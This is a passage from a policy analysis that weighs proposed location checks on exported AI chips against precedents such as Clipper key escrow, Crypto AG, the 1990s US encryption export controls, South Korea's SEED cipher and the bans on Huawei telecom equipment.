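It is unclear whether the argument was true. Dempsey said that it became "an almost immovable object" regardless, and Baker said that "nobody looked too closely" at it. Baker suggested that escrow might have been commercially acceptable if, for example, a company selling in Turkey had left the keys there, subject to Turkish courts. Nobody tried this, and officials could hardly contradict the companies about their own customers, since "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". Baker had been the NSA's lawyer while it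 promoted Clipper, so he had a reason to think that the policy could have worked. But his complaint that nobody examined the companies' argument closely applies equally well to the industry's warnings about location checks.

### Did foreign companies sell against Clipper?

CSIS goes further, saying that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives to Clipper on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, while American technology companies lost sales and had their reputations damaged. If so, Clipper would be a direct precedent for the "tracking-free" chips that ITI expects from China.

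CSIS names none of these firms. Clipper also sold so poorly that foreign competitors would have had few customers to win from it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which is just as critical of the Act, says that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. An American advisory committee did find in 1998 that encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had benefited from American policy, but it was writing about limits on exports of encryption without escrow.

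CSIS's account gives no names or sales figures, and it seems to conflate two policies, export controls and key escrow. American companies lost business abroad because Washington would not let them export strong encryption. They feared losing more if it made them include escrow, but that loss never had a chance to happen on any scale, though some foreign salesmen may well have mentioned Clipper to nervous customers.

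### Lotus Notes and the Swedish parliament

One American product that gave the US government part of each key did sell widely abroad. Lotus Notes, made by a subsidiary of IBM, was a popular program for email and shared documents. Its export version used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits. For each message, the program encrypted those 24 bits so that only the NSA could read them, and attached the result. To read the message, the NSA still had to find the other 40 bits by trial and error. The National Research Council calls this general approach partial key escrow.

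The NSA had to search only the remaining 40 bits, which allowed 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Anyone else had to search 2⁶⁴, about 16.8 million times as many. A machine that tested a billion keys a second could try all of the NSA's possible keys in about 18 minutes, while a criminal or a rival company with the same machine would need up to 585 years. Lotus could therefore truthfully tell foreign customers that its product protected them better against most attackers than an ordinary 40-bit export product would, and no worse against the NSA.

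Lotus had announced the arrangement in January 1996, but many of its customers seem to have missed the news. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the program's users included all 349 members of Sweden's parliament and about 15,000 employees of the tax authority. Lotus confirmed to the paper that the American government held part of the key. At least one Swedish official responsible for data security said he had not known.

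The Swedish reaction is evidence of embarrassment, but not necessarily of lost sales. It also shows that a government can unknowingly buy equipment with a foreign key in it, even when the seller has disclosed the key. The officials who chose an email program were probably thinking about its features and price. Journalists then turned a technical detail into a question about whether Americans could read the parliament's mail, and the reassuring comparison with weaker products was unlikely to help much. A cloud company that accepts location checks on its AI chips could face a similar story about American tracking, though it could more easily explain that nobody could read its customers' data.

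Sweden was also a friendly country with close ties to the West, yet its newspapers treated American access as a scandal. Friendly governments may be willing to share a great deal of intelligence with Washington but unable to defend in public a system that lets Washington take information without asking.

### Crypto AG

Lotus told its customers about the key, but the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 states over several decades without disclosing that many of them used weakened ciphers. In February 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed, from internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies arranged for the ciphers to be weakened so that American and German codebreakers could solve them. The German service left in the early 1990s,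 and the CIA stayed until 2018.

Crypto AG's customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and military governments in Latin America. They used its machines for diplomatic and military messages, which are much more sensitive than anything a location check reveals. They chose the company partly because it came from a neutral country, but the CIA secretly controlled it. A chip maker's apparent neutrality may therefore not protect its buyers.

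Suspicion cost the company business with some governments but not others. The Soviet Union and China distrusted its Western connections and never became customers. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, who apparently knew nothing about the owners, and held him for nine months. After his release he talked to the press about his suspicions, and several countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, then suspended or cancelled contracts. According to the CIA's history, Iran started buying again almost immediately.

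Equipment with hidden controls can therefore sell very well until buyers become suspicious, and some will carry on even then, perhaps because replacing every embassy's machines is expensive or because they doubt that another supplier would be any better. The states with the most to lose and the greatest ability to make their own machines avoided Crypto AG's from the start. This helps explain why Nvidia's denial of backdoors in August 2025 could not settle the matter for Beijing. Crypto AG had also denied the rumours, and anyone in Beijing who remembers the case knows that a company's staff can sincerely deny what its owners have done.

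Proposals such as the Chip Security Act differ from the Crypto AG case because their mechanisms are public. A buyer can consider a location check before signing a contract, rather than learning about it from the press decades later. But Crypto AG's machines were so easy to sell because buyers did not know they were compromised, and sellers of chips with announced mechanisms would not have that advantage.

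### From escrowed calls to reporting chips

The access field of a Clipper phone identified the device and carried the key to the conversation. A thief with Clipper's two key databases and the family key could have listened to every Clipper call they had recorded. A location check identifies a chip and shows roughly where it could be, but the reply doesn't help anyone read the chip's data. Someone who stole every key in a location system could fake chips' locations and might learn where some of them were.

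The strongest objections to escrow, about privacy and the secrecy of messages, therefore do not apply to location checks. Transformer makes the related point that Nvidia treats backdoors and tracking as the same problem because both could make foreign customers distrust it. That may be commercially sound, since customers do not always separate the two, and Sweden's parliament had not noticed that it had a choice. But Nvidia's view is a poor guide to what a government's own engineers would conclude after reading the specification.

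Workload attestation is closer to Clipper, particularly if a verifier needs a copy of the owner's model to check the chip's report. The proposals for dividing escrowed keys would then be relevant again, but their main weakness would remain, since local custody offers little protection if the maker could have kept a copy. An operating licence adds the danger that whoever controls it could shut the equipment down, whereas the holders of Clipper's keys could have listened to a foreign ministry's calls but not disconnected its phones.

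Buyers in the 1990s could also refuse an escrowed phone more easily than a government can refuse American AI chips in 2026. They could use other encryption, some of it free, and a small team of programmers could write more. Software cannot replace the chips, so a government might accept a mechanism in them that it would have rejected in a telephone, even if it disliked the mechanism just as much.

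## Do restrictions create foreign competitors? The encryption export controls

While Washington promoted key escrow, it also limited the strength of encryption that American companies could sell abroad. The companies warned that foreigners would write stronger programs. Foreign firms did write hundreds of encryption products, and South Korea paid for a national cipher. It is less clear how much the limits contributed to this, or whether anyone could respond to restrictions on AI chips in the same way.

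### From 40 bits to almost no limit

American law long treated encryption as a weapon. The State Department kept nearly all of it on the United States Munitions List, and the NSA advised on which products could be exported. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys. It also allowed some sales of DES, the standard 56-bit cipher, to financial institutions and to foreign companies under American control.

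At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a new rule from the department's Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), let a company export 56-bit products for two years if it presented a plan to build or market products with key recovery. The company had to renew this permission every six months by meeting the plan's milestones. Products that already had approved key recovery could use keys of any length. The 56-bit products exported under such a plan therefore came without a recovery mechanism, but their maker had to promise to develop one.

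The government relaxed the controls in stages. In 1998 it stopped asking for the promise and let insurers, health organisations and some other private buyers have longer keys. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed sales of any key length to private buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers could publish free source code without a review if they told the bureau where to find it. Foreign governments could buy ordinary retail products but needed a licence for more specialised ones. The controls never ended completely, and the Department of Commerce still required a one-time review of most encryption exports in fiscal year 2006.

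### What the missing bits were worth

A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key has about 4.7 billion trillion times as many as a 56-bit key.

Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, reported two examples of how fast an attacker could search for a key. In early 1997 a student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 networked computers, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour. Seven cryptographers had estimated in 1996 that a $10 million machine with purpose-built chips could find a 56-bit key in six minutes. The table applies both speeds to other key lengths, assuming that an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys.

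| Key length | Possible keys | Student's network | $10 million machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5.5 hours | less than a hundredth of a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 41 years | 6 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²³ years | 5 × 10¹⁶ years |

If a foreign bank used 40-bit encryption, a student could break it in an afternoon. A 56-bit key would have stopped the student but not a foreign intelligence service. By September 1998, a machine that cost only $250,000 had broken a 56-bit key. The president's advisory committee on encryption exports thought this had discredited DES, which used 56-bit keys, for protecting valuable secrets. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reprinted the committee's findings.

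Weakened AI chips keep more of their value than weakened encryption software did. A buyer can partly make up for slower chips by buying more of them, which helps explain why Chinese companies wanted so many of Nvidia's H20s. A bank could not make up for short encryption keys by buying more copies of the program. The 40-bit limit on keys therefore gave foreign buyers a stronger reason to turn to other suppliers than a rule that still allows weaker chips to be sold.

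### Counting foreign products

In May 1999, Hoffman's team at George Washington University spent about three weeks looking for encryption products from outside the United States. They posted a call on newsgroups and mailing lists and read trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new products through web searches. Adding these to a database that researchers had kept since 1993 brought the total to 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Britain had the most products (139), followed by Germany (104).

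Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. The count is probably still a reliable minimum, since even the Commerce Department cited the earlier figure of 656. But part of the increase may come from better searching. For example, Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers found five products from a single company founded in 1996.

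Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average. They had foreign products that Network Associates' laboratory had bought or downloaded, but they published no test results. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* (1999) called American encryption superior on the whole, also without test results. The NSA did evaluate 28 foreign programs for a government study released in 1996 and found that some were less secure than advertised, according to the press release in the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*.

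Quality may not have mattered much to sales, because customers could not measure it. The bureau admitted that few if any checked a product's cryptography before buying. Buyers looked at price, features and advertised strength. A foreign program labeled "128-bit" therefore had an advantage over an American one labeled "40-bit", even if it had flaws that a competent attacker could exploit.

The survey includes no estimate of how many sales American companies lost. Its best example is Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994. According to the advisory committee, Brokat broke into internet banking because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than the exported Netscape and Microsoft browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the committee worried that foreign firms would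 use stronger encryption to win the much larger business that came with it.

But the banks' customers went on using American browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. The software that banks bought from Brokat added stronger encryption to these browsers for the length of a banking session. Baltimore Technologies, with headquarters in London and Dublin, sold a similar product.

A count of products ignores how many people use each one, so a free program with a few hundred users counts as much as a Microsoft browser. Suppose one American program has a million users and 40 foreign programs have 1,000 each. The foreign programs would be 98% of the products but have less than 4% of the users. The advisory committee itself warned that counting foreign products did not accurately measure the controls' effect. Market shares would have been better evidence, but the Bureau of Export Administration and NSA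 (1996) had found no definitive statistics even on the size of the American market.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 survey long after Washington had loosened the controls. They found 546 foreign products, about a third fewer than in 1999, and 304 that they could assign to the United States. The database behind the 1999 survey had listed 963 American products in 1997. The foreign share of all known products had risen from 41% to 63%. Such counts seem to be a poor measure of competitiveness, because they would mean that American companies did much worse after the controls than under them, while the 2016 survey reports that the most widely used products were American.

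They stress that both surveys give only lower bounds, and very few of the 1999 products were still on their list. They attribute the smaller total to the internet, which let customers download a program from anywhere instead of ordering one by mail. The fall in the number of foreign products after 2000 is therefore weak evidence that the controls caused the earlier growth.

### South Korea's own cipher

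The limits had a clearer effect in South Korea, where browsers from the United States offered banks only 40-bit and later 56-bit keys. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) reports that the government therefore funded SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key. Work on SEED ran from September 1997 to December 1998, according to a presentation on the website of IPA, Japan's information-technology agency. The cipher became a Korean standard in September 1999, four months before the United States lifted the limit.

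SEED ended South Korea's reliance on American encryption but made the country more dependent on an American browser. Standard browsers did not support SEED, so banks had their customers install a plug-in. The Korea Times (2009) reported that there were versions for Microsoft's Internet Explorer and for Netscape. After Netscape declined, only the Microsoft version, which used a technology called ActiveX, was left. By 2010 Koreans could bank online only with Internet Explorer on Windows, and smartphone owners could not bank on their phones.

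Banks also made customers install antivirus software, a firewall and a program to protect what they typed. Kim and colleagues found that logging in to two Korean banks took roughly five and ten times as much data as logging in to a British one. Of the 401 volunteers they surveyed, 80 had used online banking both in Korea and abroad, and 56 of those preferred the foreign service, mostly because it was simpler or worked better with web standards. People with complaints were probably more likely to volunteer, but the technical problems were real. The system also gave customers little extra security, because nearly all of them kept their secret keys on an ordinary disk or memory stick. Two hackers stole about $386,000 from 86 accounts by recording passwords.

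The American limits better explain why South Korea developed its own encryption than why it kept using it. Washington had announced in May 1997, before work on SEED began, that it would allow strong encryption for banking, though it did not issue detailed rules for banks until September 1998. After January 2000, Korean banks could have used the encryption in ordinary browsers. But Korean rules had built online banking around a national system of digital certificates that relied on the plug-ins. By 2016 the certificate authorities had issued more than 35 million certificates. Standards University describes the system as isolated from the rest of the world since 1999.

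SEED did not make South Korea a serious competitor abroad. Schneier and colleagues found only three Korean encryption products in 2016. American companies therefore lost little, and Microsoft gained a captive market. The NSA may have lost more, since the export limits were meant to preserve its access to foreign communications. The same could happen with AI chips if a state kept buying from Nvidia for ordinary uses but made its own chips for the uses the United States most wanted to control.

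### American firms kept their lead

After the United States loosened its encryption export controls, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration still regarded American companies as the world leaders. Its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* stated that a core group of industry leaders supplied much of the world's cryptography, and that the new rules let American industry "remain the leader". The report gave no market shares, and the bureau was judging its own policy, but its view fits what Schneier and colleagues found 15 years later.

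The companies had predicted much worse. Denning reports that the chief executives of twelve large computer firms thought $30–60 billion in revenue could be at stake by 2000. Licensing records suggest a smaller problem. In fiscal year 1998, the bureau approved 1,575 applications worth about $2 billion and denied 13 worth about $2 million. It returned another 165, worth $378 million, without a decision. These figures omit sales for which companies never sought a license, which may have been most of the sales they lost.

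The US government lifted most of the limits just as the date in the executives' forecast arrived, so nobody can know what would have happened if it had kept them. Foreign encryption may never have been a serious threat to companies that sold operating systems, browsers and databases, or the government may have lifted the limits before it became one. Both are plausible, but the first explains more of the evidence. The bureau noted that American companies were strongest in general-purpose software that happened to include encryption, while markets for specialised security products were more national. Buyers would not readily give up a good database because they disliked its encryption, particularly when they could add European encryption to it.

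Some of the foreign competitors would have existed even without the limits. The advisory committee thought some countries would never rely on foreign security products. The National Research Council's *Policy Options for the Future* (1996) warned that ending export controls would not guarantee American companies foreign customers and might lead other governments to restrict imports. In January 1999, India's defence research organisation wrote that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on, and another Indian agency said it might require financial institutions to buy Indian software. The limits gave Indian officials a good reason to favour local companies, but the officials may already have wanted to do so.

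The government made it harder for itself to notice a loss of business. Export law normally required officials to consider whether buyers could get comparable products elsewhere, but Clinton's 1996 order exempted encryption from that requirement. Clinton said the relevant facts could not be made public without revealing classified information. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act is better in this respect because it includes a yearly comparison of foreign and American chips.

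### Why a chip is harder to replace than a cipher

In the earlier example, a domestic chip programme that cost 200 and saved 10 a year took 20 years to pay for itself. A cipher costs far less to develop, and one that cost 1 and saved the same amount would pay for itself in about five weeks. Slight distrust of Washington can therefore be enough reason for a government to write its own encryption, but it needs a much stronger reason to build its own chips.

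Encryption software was cheap to produce because the mathematics was public, a small team could write the program, and anyone could copy it for free. An AI chip needs an advanced factory as well as a good design. The leading factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits onto silicon, and the chips also need stacks of very fast memory that only a few companies make in quantity. The US government can press these suppliers' governments to restrict sales to a rival, but it had no comparable way to stop foreign programmers from writing encryption software with a computer and published papers.

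A new chip maker would also take longer than an encryption company to threaten American sales abroad. Once Baltimore Technologies had written its program, it could supply every bank that wanted a copy, but each AI chip takes up factory capacity. A country short of chips will usually serve its own companies first, and by the 2025 figures, Chinese makers could not come close to meeting demand at home. Restrictions on AI chips are therefore unlikely to produce competitors in 35 countries, and even a successful Chinese maker might not have many chips to sell to a buyer in Brazil for years.

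Once a rival chip industry exists, however, it would probably last longer than most of the encryption companies did. American browser makers could offer 128-bit keys abroad as soon as the rules changed. But a government that has spent tens of billions on chip factories will want to keep them busy, and it can do so with subsidies and purchasing rules even if Washington drops every restriction. South Korea kept its banking encryption software for years after the original purpose had gone, with far less invested in it than a chip industry requires.

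A foreign chip would also take more business from American companies than foreign encryption did. Brokat could add its encryption to a Microsoft browser, but a data centre that installs a Huawei chip usually installs it instead of an Nvidia one. Its programmers then have to adapt their software to the new chip, which gives the data centre a reason to buy the same kind again. The high cost of entry should protect American chip makers for longer than it protected encryption companies, but the chip makers would find it harder to win back lost customers.

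### Denial and conditions

Most of the foreign gains came because the US government refused to let companies export strong encryption. Brokat and Baltimore sold encryption with the long keys that their American competitors could not export, and South Korea developed the SEED cipher because it could not get such encryption from the United States. These cases are fairly good evidence about the effects of banning sales of advanced chips to China, but much weaker evidence about the effects of selling chips with a location check, because the check does not make a chip slower.

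There is also some evidence about conditions. Hoffman and colleagues quoted the advertising of eight foreign encryption companies. Six mentioned only the American export limits or the short keys. Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, also promised "no backdoors", and Utimaco, a German one, guaranteed that no national rule required anyone to deposit keys. CSIS was therefore right that some European companies used the absence of escrow as a selling point. However, these advertisements appeared in the key-recovery period, years after Clipper, and nobody seems to have recorded how many customers they attracted.

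The advisory committee thought key recovery had harmed even products without it. Foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption contained a back door for the US government. The committee, which included exporters, suspected this was partly deliberate and called the policy "a handy stick to beat U.S. products with". A location requirement could likewise make foreign customers suspicious of Nvidia chips that don't have the mechanism. The suspicion might fade if the policy ended. In 2016, less than three years after Snowden's first disclosures, Schneier and colleagues found that foreign companies rarely mentioned possible NSA backdoors in their marketing. The researchers expected this to change if American policy did.

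Export conditions are also harder to maintain when another country sells the same product without them. After Washington offered to allow exports of 56-bit encryption in return for promises on key recovery, Canada and apparently Britain allowed such exports more or less unconditionally. Germany was already approving them for almost any destination. No American ally could replace Nvidia so easily, so conditions on AI chips are more likely to hold, at least until another supplier can provide comparable chips.

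Companies can lose sales because of how a restriction is administered, as well as because of the restriction itself. In 1995 the State Department approved routine encryption licences in less than a week on average. By 1998, after licensing had moved to the Commerce Department, FBI and NSA reviews were taking 30 days and often 90. Germany could take two or three months over a new product, but its exporters knew they would get the licence, so they could promise delivery. American companies couldn't make that promise, and some missed contracts because foreign customers wanted firm offers within 30 days. A cloud company planning a data centre might likewise object more to an unpredictable approval process than to having its chips pinged.

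A buyer's reaction also depends on what it could buy before. The 1996 bargain gave foreign customers stronger encryption than most of them could previously buy from American companies. The Chip Security Act would instead add a mechanism to chips that many countries can already buy without one.

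## Is suspicion enough to shut out foreign equipment? The telecom bans

From 2018 onwards, a number of governments banned mobile-network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because they feared hidden access or what Beijing might later order the companies to do. None of these governments published proof that either company had used the equipment for spying or sabotage, and many other governments kept buying it. Neither company had announced any feature like a location check in its equipment, whereas a location check in AI chips would be public. Network equipment is a fairly good comparison for AI chips because it also runs closed software that the maker keeps updating, and because a country would be in serious trouble if it stopped working.

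### From Canberra to Brussels

A mobile network has a core, the central computers that route traffic and hold subscribers' details, and a radio access network, the masts and base stations that connect phones to the core. A government that distrusted Huawei but didn't want to pay for new masts could ban the company from only the core. Australia decided that this would not work for 5G, the next generation of networks. In August 2018 its government declared that vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" might leave a network badly protected, according to ECIPE's *5G and National Security*. The government named no company or country, and argued that 5G would move sensitive functions out of the core towards the masts and that officials had found no combination of technical controls that reduced the risk enough. Huawei could not have changed the result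 by opening more of its code, because the government was concerned about whose orders the company had to obey.

The United States had been suspicious for longer. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee advised American companies not to do business with Huawei, and in August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. In May 2019 President Trump issued an order against telecom equipment from "foreign adversaries", and the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for exports of American technology to Huawei. American officials also travelled abroad to persuade other governments to follow. *The US Way or Huawei* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo threatened to withhold intelligence sharing and military ties from countries that did not follow.

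Removing the equipment was expensive even in the United States, where the largest phone companies had bought almost nothing from Huawei. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small, mostly rural carriers replace their Chinese equipment. Regulators then approved costs of $4.98 billion, so the fund could at first repay only about 40% of them. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, nearly five years after ordering the programme.

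In October 2020, Sweden's telecom regulator used the conditions of its 5G auction to ban Huawei and ZTE equipment, and gave operators until January 2025 to remove what they had already installed. China seems to have punished Ericsson, the Swedish rival that stood to gain, even though Ericsson's chief executive had lobbied against the ban. In 2021 Ericsson won about 2% of a large joint order from two Chinese operators, down from about 11% of a similar order the year before.

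Germany took longer to act. In 2018 the head of its information security office told *Der Spiegel* that a ban would need proof, and that he had none. The government acted in 2024 without publishing any. Its agreement with the operators requires them to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the 5G core by the end of 2026. Operators can keep the Chinese antennas, but they must replace the systems that manage them by the end of 2029, according to Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2024). Germany was thus willing to keep foreign hardware if the software managing it came from someone else. A buyer of Nvidia chips could not easily do the same, because the chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

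For years the European Union let its members decide whether to restrict risky suppliers. In January 2020 it published a "toolbox" of voluntary measures against them. By June 2023, 24 of the 27 members had adopted it or were preparing to, but only 11 had restricted any vendor, according to the consultancy Strand Consult. Rühlig (2025) describes how far the members' policies diverged as each weighed political, economic and technological concerns differently.

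In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules that would cover data centres and cloud services as well as phone networks (Euronews, 2026). The Commission could name a foreign country as a source of risk and then treat suppliers tied to it as high-risk. Once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' parts from key equipment (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

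The member states disliked much of this. By May several had questioned whether the EU had the legal power to do it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 advances amid member states concerns over EU competence* (2026). Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reported in June that ministers considered the exclusion of suppliers the most sensitive part of the law. Governments also wanted a deadline that took account of the risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. In September, 17 telecom executives estimated that replacement would cost up to €40 billion. *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, publicized the figure widely. The executives' companies would have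 to pay, so the estimate is probably too high.

By the end of November the governments had reportedly given up the power to designate countries, because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the EU would keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment. The proposal was still not law in early December 2026, more than eight years after Australia's decision.

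### The centre that read Huawei's code

Britain tried hardest to find out whether the suspicion was justified. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as intelligence staff. From 2014 a board oversaw it. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

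This was far more access than any government has to the inside of an Nvidia chip. Huawei accredited the centre's new building, finished in 2018, to hold all of its source code. In 2019 the evaluators examined 42 individual products and the complete installations of four operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. They aimed to cover every relevant product at least once every two years, so a staff of 40 could keep up with about 80 products. A similar centre for AI chips would have far fewer products to examine, though each is much more complicated.

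The board's confidence fell as the evaluators learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* judged that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The *Annual Report 2019* offered "only limited assurance" and said that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems reported the year before. In one product the evaluators had found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some of them years out of date. Huawei's way of building software also made it hard to confirm that the programs running in British networks came from the source code the evaluators had read.

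These are signs of careless engineering, and the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. IT World Canada's article on the board's 2021 report also noted that earlier reports had blamed code quality rather than malicious activity. But a careless mistake can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor, and it is easier to deny. So although the evaluators never confirmed the suspicion, they could not clear Huawei of it.

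### Inspection overtaken

In January 2020 the British government accepted the risk of using some Huawei equipment. It kept Huawei out of the core of 5G networks and away from sensitive sites, and capped its share of the rest at 35% to limit the damage if the equipment failed or Beijing interfered with it. The NCSC thought a complete ban was also risky, because it would leave Britain dependent on two suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson. British and Australian officials shared a great deal of intelligence, so they probably disagreed less about the facts than about whether engineers could still separate a 5G network's core from its edges.

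The policy lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around different chips and tools, and the NCSC concluded it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July the government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and had until the end of 2027 to remove any they had. The minister told Parliament that the restrictions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

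The sequence suggests that the July decision resulted from a change in the supply of chips rather than from the inspections. The government already knew about Huawei's bad software in January and still let the company in, and the oversight board stated that it had no input into the decisions of 2020. The inspection centre had spent years studying one set of products, so it could say little about products that didn't exist yet.

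The chips may also have been a convenient reason for the ban. In March 2020, 38 Conservative MPs rebelled over Huawei, cutting the government's majority to 24. Jose (2021), in *UK and Huawei*, emphasises pressure from these rebels and from Washington, and notes that the ban was limited in scope. It applied to 5G, for instance, and left much of Huawei's equipment in older networks in place. The political and technical explanations are hard to separate, since the American sanctions were themselves part of the pressure. But the NCSC's argument was sensible in its own right, and the rebels had lost their vote in March.

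Huawei hoped that opening itself to inspection would earn it trust, but ten years of inspection gave Britain a long, public list of reasons to distrust it. Nokia and Ericsson had no comparable centre in Britain, so nobody published a similar list about them. Nvidia might therefore see inviting foreign governments to examine its firmware as a risk to sales. A government might decide to examine every supplier by the same method before comparing them.

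For a buyer of AI chips, the more worrying fact is that Britain and Huawei had an arrangement both could tolerate until a third country, the United States, made it unworkable. Shared control of a chip could fail in the same way if, for example, China cut off a material that the agreed factory needed, forcing the maker to redesign the chip.

### Which states restricted Huawei

The best cross-national evidence comes from Christie and colleagues, who used news reports to place 70 countries, roughly the largest third of the world's economies, on a four-step scale according to their position on 15 October 2021. Six had banned Huawei from 5G completely: Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden. In another 23, the government had put up serious obstacles or the main operators had chosen other suppliers. A further 23 remained open to Huawei, and 18 were using it without apparent restrictions.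 Accepting countries, meaning those in the last two groups, therefore outnumbered the rest by 41 to 29.

Christie and colleagues then tested three explanations with ordered logit regression, which estimates how much each factor moves a country up or down such a scale. The first was fear of China, which they measured by the size of a country's economy, its military spending and its distance from Beijing. The second was reliance on American protection, which they measured by a country's alliances, the number of American troops it hosted and the share of its weapons that came from the United States. The third was trade with either power.

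Reliance on the United States explained the most about where a country fell on the scale. The table gives the estimated probability that a country was at either end.

| Position of the country | Unrestricted use of Huawei | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Not an American ally or partner | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| American ally or partner | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest American troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most American troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
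| No American weapons | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Largest share of American weapons | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Larger economies and bigger military spenders were also more likely to reject Huawei, while distance from Beijing made no difference. Of six measures of trade, including trade with the United States, only imports from China had an effect. Countries that imported more from China were more willing to accept Huawei.

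Of the 20 countries in the sample that belonged to NATO at the time, all but Hungary and Turkey were in the two restrictive groups, compared with 11 of the other 50 countries. Li, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, also found that arms transfers from a great power were pivotal.

The estimates deserve some caution. Christie and colleagues tested the three explanations in separate models, so they did not check whether American troops still matter after accounting for a country's wealth. Their text and table also give different significance levels for some results. The group of 23 restrictive countries mixes government policy with business decisions. Norway and Portugal are in it because their operators chose other suppliers, although neither government had imposed a ban.

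Christie and colleagues did not test whether the type of government or the price of equipment affected countries' decisions. All six countries with full bans are democracies, but so are Switzerland, which was using Huawei freely, and Chile, which promised to treat all vendors alike. Democracy may have made a ban more likely, but it was not enough on its own. Price could matter a great deal. Chinese state banks have lent tens of billions of dollars to Huawei's foreign customers, and state support let the company undercut its rivals, according to WITA's *A Concise Guide to Huawei’s Cybersecurity Risks and the Global Responses*. Christie and colleagues suggest that weaker countries accepted Huawei because they were less able to withstand Chinese retaliation, but the reason may instead be that these countries had less money.

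An alliance with the United States was not enough to make a country shut Huawei out either. *Decoupling from China* (Lee, Han and Zhu, 2022) compares three close American allies in Asia. Australia and Japan shut Huawei out, while South Korea said it would not interfere in its companies' decisions. South Korea hosts more American troops than almost any other country, but it also sells a great deal to China, which had punished Korean businesses in 2017 over an American missile defence system.

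Governments that depended on Washington for their security mostly followed its advice about Huawei. They would presumably also be the readiest to accept an American mechanism in AI chips, but Washington worries least about the chips they hold. The study offers little evidence on whether Malaysia or India would accept the mechanism, except that neither country's decision about Huawei was due to a formal alliance.

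### The countries that kept buying

The true majority for Huawei was probably larger than 41 to 29, because smaller economies were more accepting and the sample leaves out most small economies. All nine African countries in the sample were in the two accepting groups. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an estimate that Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks, and stresses that African governments chose Chinese vendors deliberately and repeatedly, sometimes on openly political grounds.

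Some of them did so after a much more specific accusation than anything Australia published. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and Huawei had helped equip, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and Huawei denied it. In May 2019 the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei. Its officials may have disbelieved the story, or thought that any supplier's government would spy on them and that Huawei's terms were better.

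Kuwait and Qatar both host large American bases, and both picked Huawei for 5G. So did the two largest operators in the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States. Ecuador's main operator, by contrast, chose Nokia in 2021, after the United States had offered to help pay off the country's debt to China. Financial offers evidently won the United States some of the agreement that its warnings had not.

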